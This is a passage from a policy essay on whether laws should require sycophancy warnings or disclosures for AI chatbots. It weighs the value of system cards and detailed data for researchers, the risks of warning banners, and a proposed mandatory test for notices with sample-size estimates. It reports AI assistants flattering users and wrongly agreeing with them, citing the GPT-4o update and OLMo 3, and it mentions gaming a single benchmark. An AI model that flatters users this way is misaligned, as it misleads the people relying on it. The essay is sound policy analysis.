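Test scores are better evidence of behaviour, but they are hard for ordinary users to interpret. Someone can't tell from a score of 0.052 how often the assistant will wrongly take their side in a quarrel. Gemini's opposite rankings on two benchmarks also show that results depend heavily on the test, which companies usually choose themselves. Georgetown Law criticised OpenAI for this after the company published figures on how its chatbot responds to users with mental health problems. OpenAI had selected the categories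 and warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

Probably few users see any of these documents, because companies publish them on separate web pages and not in the chat. There seem to be no public figures on how many people read them, but Ding and colleagues' participants rarely checked even the citations they were shown. A system card is harder to find than a citation and can run to hundreds of pages.

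### Why require disclosures that don't help users decide?

A transparency law can be worthwhile even if it doesn't help anyone trust AI the right amount, because people may have a right to know certain things regardless of what they do with the information. Someone who confides in an AI companion for months, believing it is human, has been wronged even if they would have followed the same advice from an AI. This argument is strongest for requirements to disclose that a user is talking to an AI, since that fact is simple and matters to many people. It is harder to apply to explanations of reward models, since a right to know is of little use if the explanation is too technical to understand.

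Published information can also help people other than users. Few ChatGPT users have probably read OpenAI's long account of the GPT-4o update, but the attorneys general cited it as evidence in their letter. Blank and colleagues could trace some of OLMo 3's sycophancy to the models that had written its training answers because the developers had released the full dataset. The disclosures required by AB 2013 would not have been enough, because they cover whether a developer used synthetic data but not how often the preferred answer in a pair was the more sycophantic one. If the purpose is scrutiny, lawmakers should therefore require developers to give qualified researchers and regulators much more detail than users.

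Companies may also behave better when they know others will see what they do. In the research on human advisers, more people avoided a conflict of interest if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Similarly, a company that had to publish how often its assistant wrongly agreed with users might reduce that rate before publishing it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release checks in April 2025, but by August, after much public criticism, it was publishing scores. The criticism may not have been the only reason. A company under pressure could also improve its score on one benchmark without improving its assistant much, though this would be harder if independent testers sometimes changed the questions.

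Apart from the benefits of AI disclosures, these benefits come mainly from documents, data and audits that most users will never see, and none of them requires a banner in the chat.

### What could go wrong with mandatory notices?

Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings offer false protection. This danger may be greater for lawmakers than for users, because lawmakers who have required a warning may think the problem is solved and feel less urgency about the assistant's behaviour. It is also much easier for a company to prove that it displayed a warning than that the warning helped.

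Warnings can also shift blame to users. If someone acts on a flattering reply, the company can point out that it warned them the reply might be wrong. In US law, an adequate warning can defeat a claim that a company failed to warn, although it doesn't necessarily excuse a defective design. Lawmakers can limit this effect. S9051B voids any contract that makes users give up their claims under it. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* describes a pending bill on chatbots that give professional advice, which would stop companies from avoiding liability by disclosing that the chatbot isn't human. A law that required sycophancy warnings could include a similar clause.

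People may stop noticing a message that never changes. A teenager in California could see an AI disclosure, a statement that the chatbot may not be suitable for minors, a reminder to take a break and the company's own inaccuracy notice. Adding a sycophancy warning might make users pay less attention to all of them. Such fatigue is plausible but largely untested for chatbots, because the experiments on warnings measured their effects in a single session. If it does set in, the benefits after months of use are probably even smaller than the small effects those experiments found.

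Notices that people take seriously can also lead them to reject good advice. In the United States, companies can challenge a required notice in court. The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer* gives governments more freedom to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. "This assistant may sometimes agree with you when you are wrong" probably has a good chance of meeting that standard. "This assistant flatters you because of RLHF" would be harder to defend, since researchers disagree about the cause.

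Together, these objections count more against a general sycophancy banner than against transparency. There is little evidence that the banner helps, and it has several plausible drawbacks. Detailed reporting to researchers and regulators avoids most of those drawbacks.

### A law that required testing

Lawmakers could require companies to show that a notice helps before relying on it. The test would have to use the actual product with its normal settings and compare people who see the notice with people who don't. The law should require separate results for users who are right and users who are wrong, so a notice can't pass by making people doubt everything.

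Suppose a notice must clearly reduce acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right answers by more than 3 percentage points. If people normally accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and each person judges eight of each, a test would need roughly 600 people per group. This assumes that the notice reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points and doesn't affect right ones, that each person's judgements are only slightly correlated, and that the notice should have an 80% chance of passing. Paying two groups for a half-hour test would cost about $7,200 at $12 an hour, the rate Ibrahim and colleagues paid their participants.

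However, a limit of 3 points would be too high for a good assistant. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, a notice that reduces acceptance of wrong answers by 5 points prevents people from accepting 5 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers. If it also reduces acceptance of right answers by 3 points, people reject 27 more right answers. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the notice does net harm when it reduces acceptance of right answers by more than about 0.6 points. A study would need roughly 17,000 people per group and about $200,000 in payments to rule out a reduction larger than that, but a large AI company could still afford it.

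A notice that appeared only on suspicious replies would be easier to test. If half of the marked replies were wrong, the limit could be 5 points, and about 330 people per group would be enough. A testing requirement would therefore encourage companies to develop more selective notices, which would need fewer participants to test and be more likely to pass. Where errors are especially serious, as in medicine, regulators could reasonably let users reject more good answers for each error prevented.

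Personal advice has no set of correct answers to check against, so testers could use dilemmas where people agree on the verdict. A law to protect children would need to be tested with children whose parents consent.

The law should also require an independent group to run the test, set the pass mark in advance, and publish the results even if the notice fails. Some participants should use the assistant for several weeks so testers can see whether the effect fades. Companies should have the test repeated after major updates, since a warning that suits one version of an assistant may mislead users of the next. If a notice fails, the company should have to make the assistant less sycophantic, and should not be able to use the notice as a defence in court.
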